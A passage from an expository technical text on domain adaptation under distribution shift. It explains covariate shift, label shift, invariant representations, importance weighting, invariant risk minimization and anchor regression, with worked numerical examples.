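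Reweighting assumes covariate shift, which the right-hand column violates because the label in the last stretch is 1 in the source and 0 in the target. The proof of Theorem 1 avoids this objection by using the alternating points. In the last stretch, the source uses only the odd points and the target only the even ones, so no input ever has two labels. The distance and both values of λ stay about the same, and every learner still has a target risk of at least 1/2 on one of the tasks with probability at least 1/2. A method that reweights by comparing stretches of the line still treats the odd points as substitutes for the even ones. A method that needs the exact ratio of probabilities at each point cannot be applied, because the source gives the even points a probability of zero.

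### Overlap, and a very small class

So perhaps the trouble is only the lack of overlap. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, study a setting in which overlap is generous. The labelling rule is fixed, every input has at least half as much probability in the source as in the target, and the learner knows a class of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect rule for the target. They prove that no learner can reach tolerance ε with failure probability δ if its labelled source cases and unlabelled target inputs together number fewer than

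√((1 − 2(ε + δ))·|X|),

where |X| is the number of possible inputs and ε + δ is below 1/2. For ε = δ = 0.1 and 10¹² possible inputs, that comes to about 775,000.

An example with only two constant rules, "always 0" and "always 1", shows where the square root comes from. A random half of all inputs is labelled 0 and the other half 1. The source draws from all inputs, but the target draws from only one half, so one of the constant rules is perfect on the target and the learner has to find out which. An unlabelled target input helps only if it also appears in the source sample with its label. If the 775,000 are split evenly between source cases and target inputs, the chance of even one such match is about 14%. Without a match, the learner can do little better than guess at random.

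The number of cases needed here depends on the number of possible inputs. In ordinary learning, Hoeffding's bound shows that 738 labelled cases are enough to choose between two rules at this tolerance, however many inputs there are. A picture of only 40 black or white pixels has more than 10¹² possible versions. For a picture of 28 by 28 such pixels, the formula gives about 10¹¹⁸ cases.

Overlap does help to bound the target risk. If the labels are fixed and every input is at least half as probable in the source as in the target, the target risk of any rule is at most twice its source risk. This bound does not help in the example because both constant rules are wrong on half the source. According to Ben-David, the problem is easy, and needs no target data, when the learner knows that its class contains a rule that fits the source perfectly. Knowing instead that the class contains a rule that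 fits the target perfectly does not remove the lower bound.

Real pictures also have structure that the theorem leaves out, since changing one pixel rarely changes what a picture shows. Ben-David gives a guarantee for copying the label of the nearest source case, provided that nearby inputs usually share a label. This adds another structural assumption, and the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows. With ten features, halving the part of the error bound that depends on the sample takes 2,048 times as many source cases.

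### Making source and target look alike

Many methods try to remove the distance between the source and target distributions. A neural network recodes its input into an internal representation before it predicts, and these methods train the network so that source and target inputs have nearly the same distribution after recoding, while the source risk stays low. In the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), published in 2016, a second network learns to distinguish source representations from target ones, while the first learns to make them indistinguishable. In terms of the bound, such a method minimises the source risk and the distance but does not control λ.

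λ can get worse in the process. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in one dimension. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, with the label 1 above −1/2. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, with the label 1 below 3/2. The rule "1 between −1/2 and 3/2" is perfect on both. Now recode the inputs by adding 1 to those from the source and subtracting 1 from those of the target. Both distributions become uniform between 0 and 1, a perfect match. But the label 1 now belongs to the upper half in the source and to the lower half in the target. Any rule built on this representation has risks that add up to 1, so the better it fits the source, the worse it does on the target.

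For rules that predict 1 on an interval, the recoding lowers the distance from 1 to 0 but raises λ from 0 to 1. Their sum is still 1, and the problem has moved from the distance, which the learner can measure, to λ, which it cannot.

The training objective does not penalise that recoding. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) illustrates the problem with a choice between two variables. Each case consists of two numbers between −1 and 1, and the label is 1 when the second number is positive. The two numbers always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. Keeping only one number, whichever it is, matches the distributions and fits the source perfectly, because the sign of either number determines the label there. On the target, the rule learned from the second number is always right, and the rule learned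 from the first is always wrong. A good representation therefore exists, but there is no way to tell from the training data which of the two it is.

A further obstacle arises when label frequencies differ between two places. If the representation has the same distribution at two clinics, any rule that uses only that representation classifies the same share of patients as ill at both. When 10% are ill at one clinic and 30% at the other, that share must differ from the true shares by at least 20 percentage points in total, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.20. Zhao and colleagues prove a numerically weaker bound of this type that also covers representations whose distributions match only approximately.

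Zhao and colleagues also trained a DANN on digit recognition, moving between handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers. Accuracy on the target rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source kept rising. The digits are not equally frequent in these datasets, so the decline fits the theory, though the curves alone can't show that label frequencies caused it. Matching the distributions often helps, as the early rise suggests, and they acknowledge its successes in several applications. But the method gives the learner no way to notice, without target labels, when matching has stopped helping.

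### When both conditions hold, and what a few labels change

The bound does show that a small distance and a small λ are together sufficient for low target risk, given plenty of source data. With that much data, a learner can get close to the lowest source risk in H, which is never more than λ, so its target risk is at most about 2λ plus the distance. If the distance is 0.02 and λ is 0.03, the target risk is at most about 0.08, plus sampling error. Ben David and colleagues conclude that the covariate shift assumption is in a sense irrelevant in this setting, because it cannot replace a small distance or a small λ and is redundant when both are small.

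This guarantee is modest. It applies to a learner fitted only to the source data, with the target inputs used only to measure the distance. Ben-David remarks that such results can be read as describing when domain adaptation is *not* needed. They identify harmless shifts but don't provide a way to handle the others.

The guarantee also depends on having grounds to believe that λ is small. Sometimes there are some. Users mostly agree on what counts as spam, and a radiologist who reads scans equally well at two hospitals shows that the scans contain the information needed. The radiologist's success doesn't prove that λ is small, though, because the radiologist's method may not be among the rules in H, or may depend on details that a learned representation has discarded.

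Where such grounds are missing, a few target labels can help. In each of the paired tasks above, the two possible targets had the same inputs and opposite labels, so one labelled case would have been enough to choose between them. Real tasks are less clear-cut, but 100 labelled target cases are enough to measure a finished rule's risk to within about 10 percentage points. They also put a ceiling on λ, since λ is at most the combined risk of any rule.

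Labelled target examples can also be used in training. Ben-David and colleagues minimise a weighted average of the two error rates, with weight α on the target and 1 − α on the source. The weighted risk then differs from the target risk by at most (1 − α) times the sum of the distance and λ. A higher α reduces this bias but relies more on the small target sample. In their sentiment classification tests, intermediate weights did better than using only the source, only the target, or weighting every example equally.

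In the simplified form of the bound in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, the source data stop helping once the number of target labels reaches the VC dimension of H divided by the square of that same sum. With a VC dimension of 10, this takes 1,000 target labels if the sum is 0.1 and 112 if it is 0.3. Because the sum includes λ, a team can't work out the best weight from unlabelled data and would have to hold back some of its target labels to choose it.

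## Assuming that one part of the distribution stays fixed

Covariate shift and label shift each hold one factor of the joint distribution fixed, so the learner only has to learn how the other changes. Under further conditions, unlabelled target inputs are enough to do this, and each assumption then provides a complete method for estimating target risk and training a model. However, the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions on the same data.

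### Covariate shift and importance weighting

If P(Y|X) is the same in source and target, the target differs only in how often each input occurs. The learner can compensate by counting some source cases more heavily than others. Let the weight of an input be w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). In the target, input x with label y has probability Q(x)P(y|x), which is w(x) times its probability in the source, so

R_Q(f) = E_P[w(X)·loss(f(X), Y)].

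The right-hand side is an average over the source, so the weighted average loss on labelled source cases estimates the target risk. A learner can train a model by minimising this estimate, a method called importance weighting.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 labelled records, 50 of them from old patients, and needs a model for a town where half the patients are old. If the inputs in the two places differ only in the mix of ages, each old patient's record gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10, and every other record gets 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. The 50 records from old patients then count as much as the other 950 together.

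With many features, nobody can find the weights this way. Dive into Deep Learning recommends training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and using its odds as the weights. Mixing the 1,000 hospital records with 1,000 unlabelled patients from the town gives 550 old patients, 500 from the town and 50 from the hospital. The odds that an old patient comes from the town are 10 to 1, so each old patient's hospital record gets a weight of 10. Any error in the classifier carries over into the weights.

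Weighting does not always improve training. Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf (2015) point out in *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* that the distribution of inputs is in theory irrelevant to modelling P(Y|X). A flexible model with plenty of data everywhere would learn the same relation with or without weights. Weights matter when the model is too simple to fit everywhere, because they move its errors towards cases that are rare in the target.

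### Overlap and effective sample size

The formula divides by P(x), so it requires the overlap condition, which says that every input that can occur in the target must have nonzero probability in the source. If the hospital had no records of old patients, the weight assigned to them would be infinite, and there would be no records to apply it to.

Even when overlap holds, uneven weights make the estimate noisier. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

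n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the example the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 5,263, so the effective sample size is about 190. If losses vary equally among old and young patients, the weighted average is about as reliable as a plain average over 190 records from the town. If the 1,000 records included 10 old patients, each would have a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would be about 40.

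Dive into Deep Learning suggests a common remedy, which is to cap the weights. A cap of 5 raises the effective sample size from 190 to about 372, but old patients then make up a third of the weighted records, although they are half of the town's patients. If the model is wrong for 30% of old patients and 10% of the others, its risk in the town is 20%, but the capped weights, rescaled to add up to one, give an estimate of about 17%.

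Overlap is harder to satisfy when source labels are missing systematically. A bank, for example, learns about repayment only from the applicants it lent to. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) gives conditions under which the target risk is still identifiable in such cases. As before, P(Y|X) must stay fixed and the supports must overlap. Whether a label was recorded must also be random given X, and every kind of applicant must have had some chance of having a label recorded. A bank that never lends to applicants below a certain income fails the last condition, no matter how many records it keeps.

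Where overlap fails, a model can decline to answer. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) study learners that have this option and receive unlabelled target inputs, assuming that one rule from a known class of finite VC dimension labels every case. Their algorithm fits a rule to the source, sorts the cases by predicted label, and within each group declines the target cases that it can clearly distinguish from source cases. It answers wrongly on at most a share ε of the target and declines at most a share ε of the source. It may decline much more of the target, up to ε plus the total variation distance between the two input distributions (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of inputs). If the hospital had no records of old patients, that distance would be 0.50, and the model could turn away every old patient in the town and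 still meet the guarantee.

### How much a source label is worth

Overlap as defined above either holds or fails. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, replace this with a scale. They take a small ball B(x,r) of radius r around a target input x and compare the probability that each distribution gives it. With distances scaled so that the largest is 1, the transfer exponent is the smallest γ for which some constant C > 0 satisfies

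P(B(x,r)) ≥ C·r^γ·Q(B(x,r))

for every radius and practically every target input. If no weight exceeds 10, then γ = 0, with C = 1/10. Now suppose target inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, while the density of source inputs falls to zero at 0 in proportion to |x|. The weight at 0 is infinite, but γ is only 1. If some target inputs have no source inputs anywhere near them, γ is infinite.

The exponent γ determines how many target labels the source labels are worth. Kpotufe and Martinet assume that the probability of a label changes smoothly with the input, which rules out the alternating labels of the previous section. In the simplest case, inputs are one-dimensional and spread fairly evenly over the target, and the label probability changes at most in proportion to distance. Then n source labels are worth about n^(3/(3+γ)) target labels, up to constant factors. For example, 10,000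 source labels are worth about 10,000 target labels when γ = 0, 1,000 when γ = 1, and 100 when γ = 3.

No method can achieve a better rate over the whole class of problems with a given γ, even with exact knowledge of both input distributions, so more unlabelled data can't improve this rate. Nobody knows γ in practice, but Kpotufe and Martinet also give a procedure that comes close to the best rate without requiring its value. The procedure collects a target label only where an input has too few labelled neighbours.

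The exponent γ also depends on the direction of transfer. When the source is a broad collection of images and the target is a specialised subset of lower dimension, γ is the difference between the two dimensions. If the source and target are swapped, γ is infinite.

### Label shift and the confusion matrix

Under label shift, P(X|Y) stays fixed, and the learner weights each training case with label y by Q(y)/P(y). It knows P(y) but can't count Q(y) because it has no target labels. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) estimates Q(y) from a classifier's predictions.

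A classifier's prediction depends only on the input. If ill people produce the same inputs in both places, the classifier must be right about the same share of them. At the clinic, the test is positive for 90% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. If a share q of the patients at another clinic is ill, the share of positive tests there is

0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.7q,

and q is therefore (share of positives − 0.2)/0.7.

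With more labels there is one such equation for each possible prediction i:

Q(f(X) = i) = Σ_j P(f(X) = i, Y = j)·w_j.

The probabilities on the right make up the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier predicts i when the true label is j. The learner estimates this matrix from labelled source data, and estimates the left-hand sides by counting the classifier's predictions on unlabelled target data. Solving the equations gives the weights w_j, which the learner can use to retrain. Lipton and colleagues note that epidemiologists used a precursor of this estimator in the 1960s.

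The method requires that label shift hold, that every label in the target also occur in the source, and that the confusion matrix be invertible. The classifier may be biased and fairly inaccurate, but its predictions must be distributed differently for different labels. A test that came out positive equally often for the ill and the healthy would give no information about q. Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, states the general requirement that the distributions P(X|Y=j) be linearly independent. In particular, no label's input distribution may be a mixture of the other labels' input distributions.

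A test that barely distinguishes the ill from the healthy gives an imprecise estimate of q. Among 1,000 patients, a share of positives near one half has a sampling error of about 3 percentage points. The clinic's correction divides that error by 0.7, so the estimate of q is uncertain by about 4 points. If the test were positive for 55% of the ill and 45% of the healthy, the correction would divide by 0.1, and the estimate would be uncertain by 31 points.

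The equations have one unknown per label, however many features the input has, so the method works on images. Lipton and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits and found that its error fell faster with more data than the error of a method that matches the inputs directly, which they could not run on more than about 8,000 examples. They created the shifts by resampling the labels, which guaranteed label shift, so the experiments support the estimator but provide little evidence about how often the assumption is true.

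### Two readings of the same clinic

Now suppose 55% of the patients at a second clinic test positive, compared with 27% at the first. There are no diagnoses yet.

Under covariate shift, a patient who tests positive is still ill with probability 1/3 and one who tests negative with probability 1/73, so the share of ill patients is 0.55/3 + 0.45/73, or about 19%. Under label shift, the share is (0.55 − 0.20)/0.7, or 50%, and the probability of illness given a test result also changes. Of 1,000 patients, 450 are ill and test positive while 100 are healthy and test positive, so a patient who tests positive is ill with probability 450/550, or about 82%.

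| Per 1,000 patients | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and ill | 183 | 450 |
| Positive and healthy | 367 | 100 |
| Negative and ill | 6 | 50 |
| Negative and healthy | 444 | 400 |
| Risk of "follow the test" | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Risk of "everybody is healthy" | 0.19 | 0.50 |

Someone who assumes covariate shift should call everybody healthy, at least under the simple loss, while someone who assumes label shift should follow the test. A doctor would also treat negative results differently, since 1 in 73 patients who test negative is ill under covariate shift, compared with 1 in 9 under label shift. Both columns contain 550 positive and 450 negative tests, so even a million more unlabelled patients would not help decide between the two assumptions.

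Knowing why the share of positives rose could help decide between the two assumptions. In an outbreak, more people are ill and the test works as before, which is label shift. The second clinic might instead be a referral centre, where other doctors send patients more often after a positive test. If they select patients by the test result alone, a positive patient's chance of being ill stays at 1/3, which is covariate shift. The clinic might also have received a bad batch of tests. If 10% of its patients are ill, as at the first clinic, and the test still detects 90% of them, a false-alarm rate of about 51% would also make 55% of results positive. Neither assumption would then hold, and a positive patient would be ill with probability 16%.

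The usual rule of thumb is to assume covariate shift when the input causes the label and label shift when the label causes the input, because the process that turns a cause into its effect can stay the same when the cause becomes more or less common. Lipton and colleagues warn that neither assumption is exactly true if something hidden influences both the input and the label. The rule is also incomplete because it ignores how the data were selected. At the referral centre, the illness still causes the test result, but patients are selected by that result, so covariate shift is the right assumption.

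Sometimes both assumptions hold. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of an input that completely determines the label, as when no picture could be taken for both a cat and a dog. The label-shift method is then often the better choice, because labels are much simpler than images.

A few target labels can show which assumption holds if the candidates predict very different label frequencies. Suppose the clinic follows up 20 patients with positive tests. It should expect about 7 to be ill under covariate shift and about 16 under label shift. If it chooses label shift whenever at least 12 are ill, its chance of choosing wrongly between the two is below 1.5%, whichever is true. The same 20 patients would not reliably distinguish covariate shift from the bad batch.

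In practice, diagnoses come in one at a time, and checking an ordinary test after each one until the result looks convincing inflates its error rate. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) instead uses a sequential test, whose error guarantee holds no matter when the user stops. The user first proposes a correction from outside knowledge, such as a regulatory specification, and the test checks it against the target labels as they arrive. The test can confirm that the correction is consistent with those labels, but it does not measure how large the shift is.

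### When unlabelled data can refute label shift

Under label shift, the target inputs must look like a mixture of the source's ill and healthy patients in some proportion. With only one test, this limit is weak, because only a share of positives below 20% or above 90% would refute label shift, and only in a sample large enough to rule out chance.

More features make the check stricter. Suppose each patient also takes a second test, which at the first clinic is positive for 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. At the second clinic, 55% test positive on the first test and 20% on the second. The first figure implies that 50% are ill, and the second implies (0.20 − 0.10)/0.7, or about 14%. No share of ill patients fits both figures, so label shift can be ruled out without diagnosing anyone at the second clinic. Lipton and colleagues propose a general version that estimates the weights, applies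 them to the source cases and compares the weighted inputs with the target's. If label shift holds, the two should differ by no more than sampling error.

Such a check can't rule out covariate shift, because any distribution of inputs can be combined with the old P(Y|X) to give a possible target, as long as the supports overlap. So target inputs that pass the check for label shift are also consistent with covariate shift, and the clinic can't tell from them which shift occurred.

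### Letting both factors change

An outbreak can also happen at a referral centre. Suppose illness rises to 30%, which raises the share of positive tests to 41%, and selection by test result then raises that share to 55%. A positive patient is now ill with probability 66%, between the two earlier answers. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies combinations of this kind, in which a label shift follows a covariate shift or the reverse, and notes criticism that neither assumption alone is sufficient for common tasks. The broader assumption is easier to believe, but by itself it leaves the clinic with a continuous range of answers, whereas each of the narrower assumptions gave only one.

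*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) relaxes the assumptions but can still give a single answer. Under sparse joint shift, the label and at most m of the d features may change together in any way, but the distribution of the remaining features, given the label and those m features, stays fixed. Special cases include label shift, where m = 0, and covariate shift confined to a few features.

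Suppose age is the feature that shifts, and in every age group the test still comes back positive for 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. If 55% of old patients and 34% of young patients test positive at the second clinic, applying the label-shift formula to each group separately gives illness rates of 50% and 20%. When nobody knows which features shifted, Chen and colleagues' method searches for a small set of features, and for weights that depend only on those features and the label, so that the weighted source inputs match the target inputs.

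The match identifies the target only if the remaining features still distinguish the labels, in the same sense of linear independence as before. Chen and colleagues show that this requires m to be at most half of d. If m is larger, two competing explanations can together involve every feature, leaving no fixed feature that could be used to decide between them. If the clinic's single test is the only feature, then d = 1 and the method can work only if m = 0.

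In a simulated shift on COVID-19 test data, Chen and colleagues raised the share of positive cases from 40% in both age groups to 80% among older people and 50% among younger ones. The model's accuracy differed by 15.5 percentage points between source and target. Their method estimated this gap at 16.7 points, the confusion-matrix method at 26.3, and a covariate-shift method at 1.6. On real differences between states in employment data, their method's typical error was about 3 points, compared with 5.2 for each of the two older methods. The results were less clear on insurance data from different years, where the two versions of their method had errors of 1.7 and 2.2 and the confusion-matrix method had an error of 2.1.

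*Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (Choi, 2026) lets the weight depend on input and label together but restricts it to a formula with a few unknown coefficients. The method picks the coefficients whose implied target inputs match the observed ones, but more than one setting can match. In one of Choi's examples, the formula has three coefficients and the outcome is either positive or negative, with a probability that depends smoothly on the input. For any setting of the coefficients, another setting yields exactly the same target inputs but replaces the probability p of a positive outcome with 1 − p at every input, so the earlier problem of flipped labels recurs. Choi removes the ambiguity by leaving one term out of the formula, but one cannot tell from the target inputs whether that term was really absent.

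Choi also tests the correction when its formula is right but the inputs carry little information. The models return sets of values that should contain the true outcome 90% of the time. When inputs and outcomes both shifted, uncorrected sets contained it 75.5% of the time, sets corrected with weights for the inputs alone 81.5%, and sets corrected with joint weights 90.4%. Choi then made the source inputs less informative about the sign of the outcome. The joint correction's coverage fell to 81.9% when the signal was weak and to 72.7% when the inputs carried no information about the sign. The true weights would have kept coverage near 90% throughout. An alternative estimator, which handled the inputs first and the outcome second, still reached 90.4% with the weak signal but only 70.5% with none. A better estimator can therefore recover some of the lost coverage, but only while the target inputs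 still depend on the quantity being estimated.

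## Assuming that causal mechanisms stay fixed

When a problem has several variables, knowing what causes what splits the joint distribution more finely than covariate shift and label shift do. Each variable has a mechanism, which produces its value from its direct causes and some noise, and the joint distribution is the product of all the mechanisms:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | causes of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | causes of vₙ).

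According to the principle of independent mechanisms, one causal mechanism can change while the others stay the same. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is that a real change of environment usually alters only a few mechanisms. For example, a lab's new machine changes the readings but not the illness it measures.

### A worked example

Suppose X1 is a patient's exposure to a toxin, Y is the severity of the resulting illness, and X2 is a lab's reading of that severity. In suitable units, all three have mean zero, and

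- X1 has variance 1,
- Y = X1 + noise of variance 1,
- X2 = Y + noise of variance v.

Only v depends on the lab. It is 0.1 in training and 10 in deployment.

Consider a rule that puts weight b on the reading and 1 − b on the exposure. The exposure cancels out of the rule's error, which leaves 1 − b times the noise in Y and b times the noise in the reading. The expected squared error is therefore

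(1 − b)² + b²v,

which is smallest at b = 1/(1 + v). In training that means a weight of 10/11 on the reading.

| Expected squared error | Training lab (v = 0.1) | Deployment lab (v = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule fitted in training | 0.09 | 8.3 |
| Exposure alone | 1 | 1 |
| Predict 0 for everybody | 2 | 2 |
| Best rule for that lab | 0.09 | 0.91 |

At the second lab, the fitted rule does much worse than a rule that ignores both inputs. A rule that uses only exposure has the same error everywhere, because the mechanism by which exposure causes illness doesn't change.

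Exposure alone is stable, but at the training lab it has eleven times the error of the fitted rule, and the fitted rule has the lower error at every lab with v below 1.2. Someone who expects v to be low at most labs should probably keep using the readings. Exposure alone is better for guarding against the worst case, because if v has no upper limit, any nonzero weight on the reading can produce an arbitrarily large error.

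### Updating only what changed

A learner that knows the mechanisms doesn't have to discard the reading. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) describes the hope that an agent with the right causal model could adapt to a shift by updating only the few mechanisms that changed. In the example, only v needs updating. If a model instead factors the same joint distribution into P(X2), P(X1|X2) and P(Y|X1,X2), all three factors change with the lab. For problems with one cause and one effect, the paper finds that the causal model adapts faster by a large factor when the distribution of the cause changes.

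The update may not need labels. The variance of the readings is 2 + v, so if it rises from 2.1 to 12, the learner can infer that v is now 10. Lowering the weight on the reading to 1/11 then gives the best possible error, 0.91.

But this works only if the change was in the lab. Suppose the lab still has v = 0.1, but patients have become more varied, so that the noise in Y has variance 10.9 instead of 1. The readings again have variance 12, and their relation to exposure is the same as before. If all the noise is Gaussian, the two cases produce exactly the same distribution of inputs, so we can't tell them apart with any number of unlabelled patients. Assuming sparsity doesn't help either, because each case changes a single mechanism. In the second case the reading is very accurate, and the original rule has an error of about 0.17, while the "updated" rule has an error of about 9.

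### Invariant causal prediction

The methods so far require knowing which input is the cause. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) try to identify the cause by comparing environments.

The assumption is that some set of inputs S* predicts Y in the same way in every environment. In the linear version, Y is a weighted sum of the inputs in S* plus noise that is independent of them. The weights and the noise distribution are the same in all environments, but everything else about the inputs may change. The direct causes of Y form such a set if no environment changes the mechanism that produces Y and no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes.

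For every subset of the inputs, the procedure tests whether a regression of Y on that subset has the same coefficients and residual variance in all environments. It rejects the subsets that fail the test, then returns the inputs that appear in *every* remaining subset.

If each test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most 5%, then S* passes its test with probability at least 95%. When S* passes, any input common to all the sets that pass must be in S*. So with probability at least 95%, the procedure selects no input outside S*.

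The procedure may well return no causes. Suppose the data come from two towns whose labs have v = 0.1 and v = 0.3. The reading alone fails the test, since its coefficient falls from 0.95 to 0.87. The two inputs together also fail, and exposure alone passes. But the empty set passes too, because severity has the same distribution in both towns. The procedure returns only the inputs that appear in every passing set, so here it returns none. If exposure also varies more in the second town, with a variance of 2 for example, then severity varies more there, the empty set fails, and the procedure correctly returns exposure.

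With data from only one environment, the procedure always returns an empty set of causes, and adding environments can only enlarge the set it could identify. I think this caution suits a method meant to make causal claims, but it is less helpful to somebody who needs a prediction.

 The search also becomes unmanageable quickly, since 30 inputs have more than a billion subsets.

### Invariant risk minimization

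Testing subsets of the inputs makes sense when they are things like exposure and lab readings, but makes little sense for pixels, which don't cause anything in a picture. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) describe a network trained to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The network learns to recognize the landscapes, so it misclassifies a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% do in another's, the difference is evidence that grass is not part of what makes something a cow.

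Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation of the input such that one and the same classifier, placed on top of it, is optimal in every training environment. Solving that problem exactly is generally infeasible, as *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead. Their practical version, IRMv1, chooses the predictor Φ that minimises

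Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ·(slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ],

where Rₑ is the risk in environment e. The slope shows whether multiplying all predictions by some number other than 1 would help in that environment. If it would, the predictor is not optimal there and pays a penalty, whose size λ controls.

On the lab example this works with any two labs. For a rule with weight a on exposure and b on the reading, half the slope is

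(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1) + b²v.

This expression must be zero at both labs. Only its last term differs between them, so b must be 0, and then a must be 0 or 1. Setting a = 0 predicts 0 for everyone, which is invariant but useless. The risk term in the objective rules that out, so a = 1 and the predictor uses only exposure.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that in linear problems, if the input has d dimensions and the representation keeps r of them, d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments are enough for invariance in training to imply invariance everywhere. If d = 10 and r = 5, that is seven environments. The result holds even if the observed inputs are a scrambled mixture of stable and unstable variables. It also allows the amount of noise in Y to vary, which invariant causal prediction does not. The researchers could not prove a similar theorem for nonlinear problems, although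 two environments were often enough in their experiments.

### How many environments are enough

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found the exact number of training environments that invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs in a simple model of classification. The label is +1 or −1. Some hidden features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while d_e others, called environmental features, relate to it differently across environments. The learner observes a mixture of all these features and has unlimited data from E environments. When the mixture is linear, IRM's best solution is the optimal invariant predictor if and only if E is greater than d_e.

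Below the threshold, IRM can select a predictor that relies on unstable features. Suppose two environmental features average 2 and 1 times the label at one training hospital and 1 and 2 times the label at another, with equal noise throughout. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 3 times the label at both hospitals. The sum therefore satisfies IRM's constraint, and IRM selects a predictor that includes it because the extra information lowers the risk. At a new hospital where the averages are −2 and −1, the sum averages −3 times the label, so it points to the wrong label. A third training hospital with averages of 1 and 1 would have ruled out the sum and every other weighting of the two features.

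Three hospitals are easy to find, but images may have hundreds of environmental features, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect far fewer environments than environmental features in practice.

Outside the linear case, more training environments may not help unless they roughly cover the range of possible ones. The proof constructs a predictor that uses only the stable features close to the training environments and uses all features everywhere else, as ordinary training would. With 1,000 environmental features, the region outside the training environments' vicinity can contain fewer than three in a hundred trillion training cases, so the predictor's behavior there barely affects the penalty. A new environment some distance away lies almost entirely in that region, and if the correlations reverse there, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

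This is the indistinguishability argument again. The theorem shows that a low value of IRM's objective is no evidence that training has avoided such a contrived predictor, although it does not show that training a real network would produce one. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to several proposed alternatives to IRM.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, later showed that IRMv1 can miss natural invariances even on very simple problems like the ones that motivated it, and can then do worse than ordinary training. They traced this to the gap between the penalty and the original definition, and also found that the method is extremely sensitive to sampling error.

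Some of IRMv1's problems can be fixed. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), Huh and Baidya compare IRMv1 with their own alternative on toy problems. On one classification task, IRMv1's training and test losses were both 0.69, the loss of a model that gives the two labels equal probability, so it had apparently found the useless invariant solution. A different optimisation method lowered its test loss to 0.51, and their alternative reached 0.47, the same as a model built with knowledge of which feature to use. However, these toy problems have a known invariant predictor. In *Moment Alignment* (2025), Chen, Si and colleagues argue that such predictors generally do not exist in practice unless somebody has trained or processed the features to create one.

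### Anchor regression

Predicting from exposure alone protects against any variation in lab quality, which is more protection than most people need. *Anchor regression* (2018) lets users choose a compromise between ordinary regression and full invariance, under weaker assumptions than inferring causal effects would require. An anchor is a variable from outside the system, such as the hospital or batch a case came from, and the method requires it only during training.

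When the anchor records the environment, the method splits the squared error into the part due to differences between the environments' average residuals and the rest. It multiplies the first part by a number γ and minimises the total. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares.

Suppose two labs are equally precise, with v = 0.1, but one reads 1 unit too high and the other 1 unit too low. For weight b on the reading, the method minimises

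(1 − b)² + 0.1b² + γb².

That equals the ordinary error at labs whose readings are off by √γ. So γ = 25 protects against biases of up to 5 units, five times those in the training data. It lowers the weight on the reading from 0.48 to 0.04. This reduces the error at a lab whose readings are 5 units off from about 6 to 0.96, but raises the error at the training labs from 0.52 to 0.93.

Anchor regression protects only against shifts of the kind that the anchor produced. In the original example, the labs differed in precision but not in bias, so every rule has average residuals of zero at every lab. The penalty is therefore zero, and anchor regression becomes ordinary regression.

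A very large γ may not lead to the causal rule either. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) reports a configuration in which it does not, and a change to the example shows how this can happen. Suppose one environment raises both the exposure and the lab's bias by 1 unit, while the other lowers both by 1. A rule with weights of 0.05 on exposure and 0.48 on the reading makes the two effects cancel, so the average residuals are equal in both environments. This rule also has a smaller error than one that uses exposure alone, but it is still vulnerable to a change in the lab's bias alone.

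### Can ordinary training find the invariant rule?

*Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) argues that special methods may be unnecessary when the training environments differ enough. Ordinary training, which pools all the data and minimises the average loss, would then approach the invariant predictor even though it is not designed to find it.

Zheng and Teng's main experiment uses coloured digits, a test that Arjovsky and colleagues designed. The label depends on the digit's shape, but 25% of labels are flipped at random, so a model that uses only shape can be right 75% of the time. Each digit is also red or green. The colour disagrees with the label in 10% of cases in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the unseen environment. When Zheng and Teng replaced the 20% environment with one at 50%, the accuracy of an ordinarily trained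 model on the unseen environment rose from 28.3% to 49.5%. A model trained on grey digits reached 64.5%.

The improvement is real, but it comes from colour becoming less reliable in the pooled data, not from differences between environments. Colour used to be right 85% of the time in the pool, more often than shape, and is now right only 70% of the time. Ordinary training uses only the pooled data, and equal amounts of data from environments where colour is wrong 10% and 50% of the time have the same distribution as data from two identical environments where it is wrong 30% of the time.

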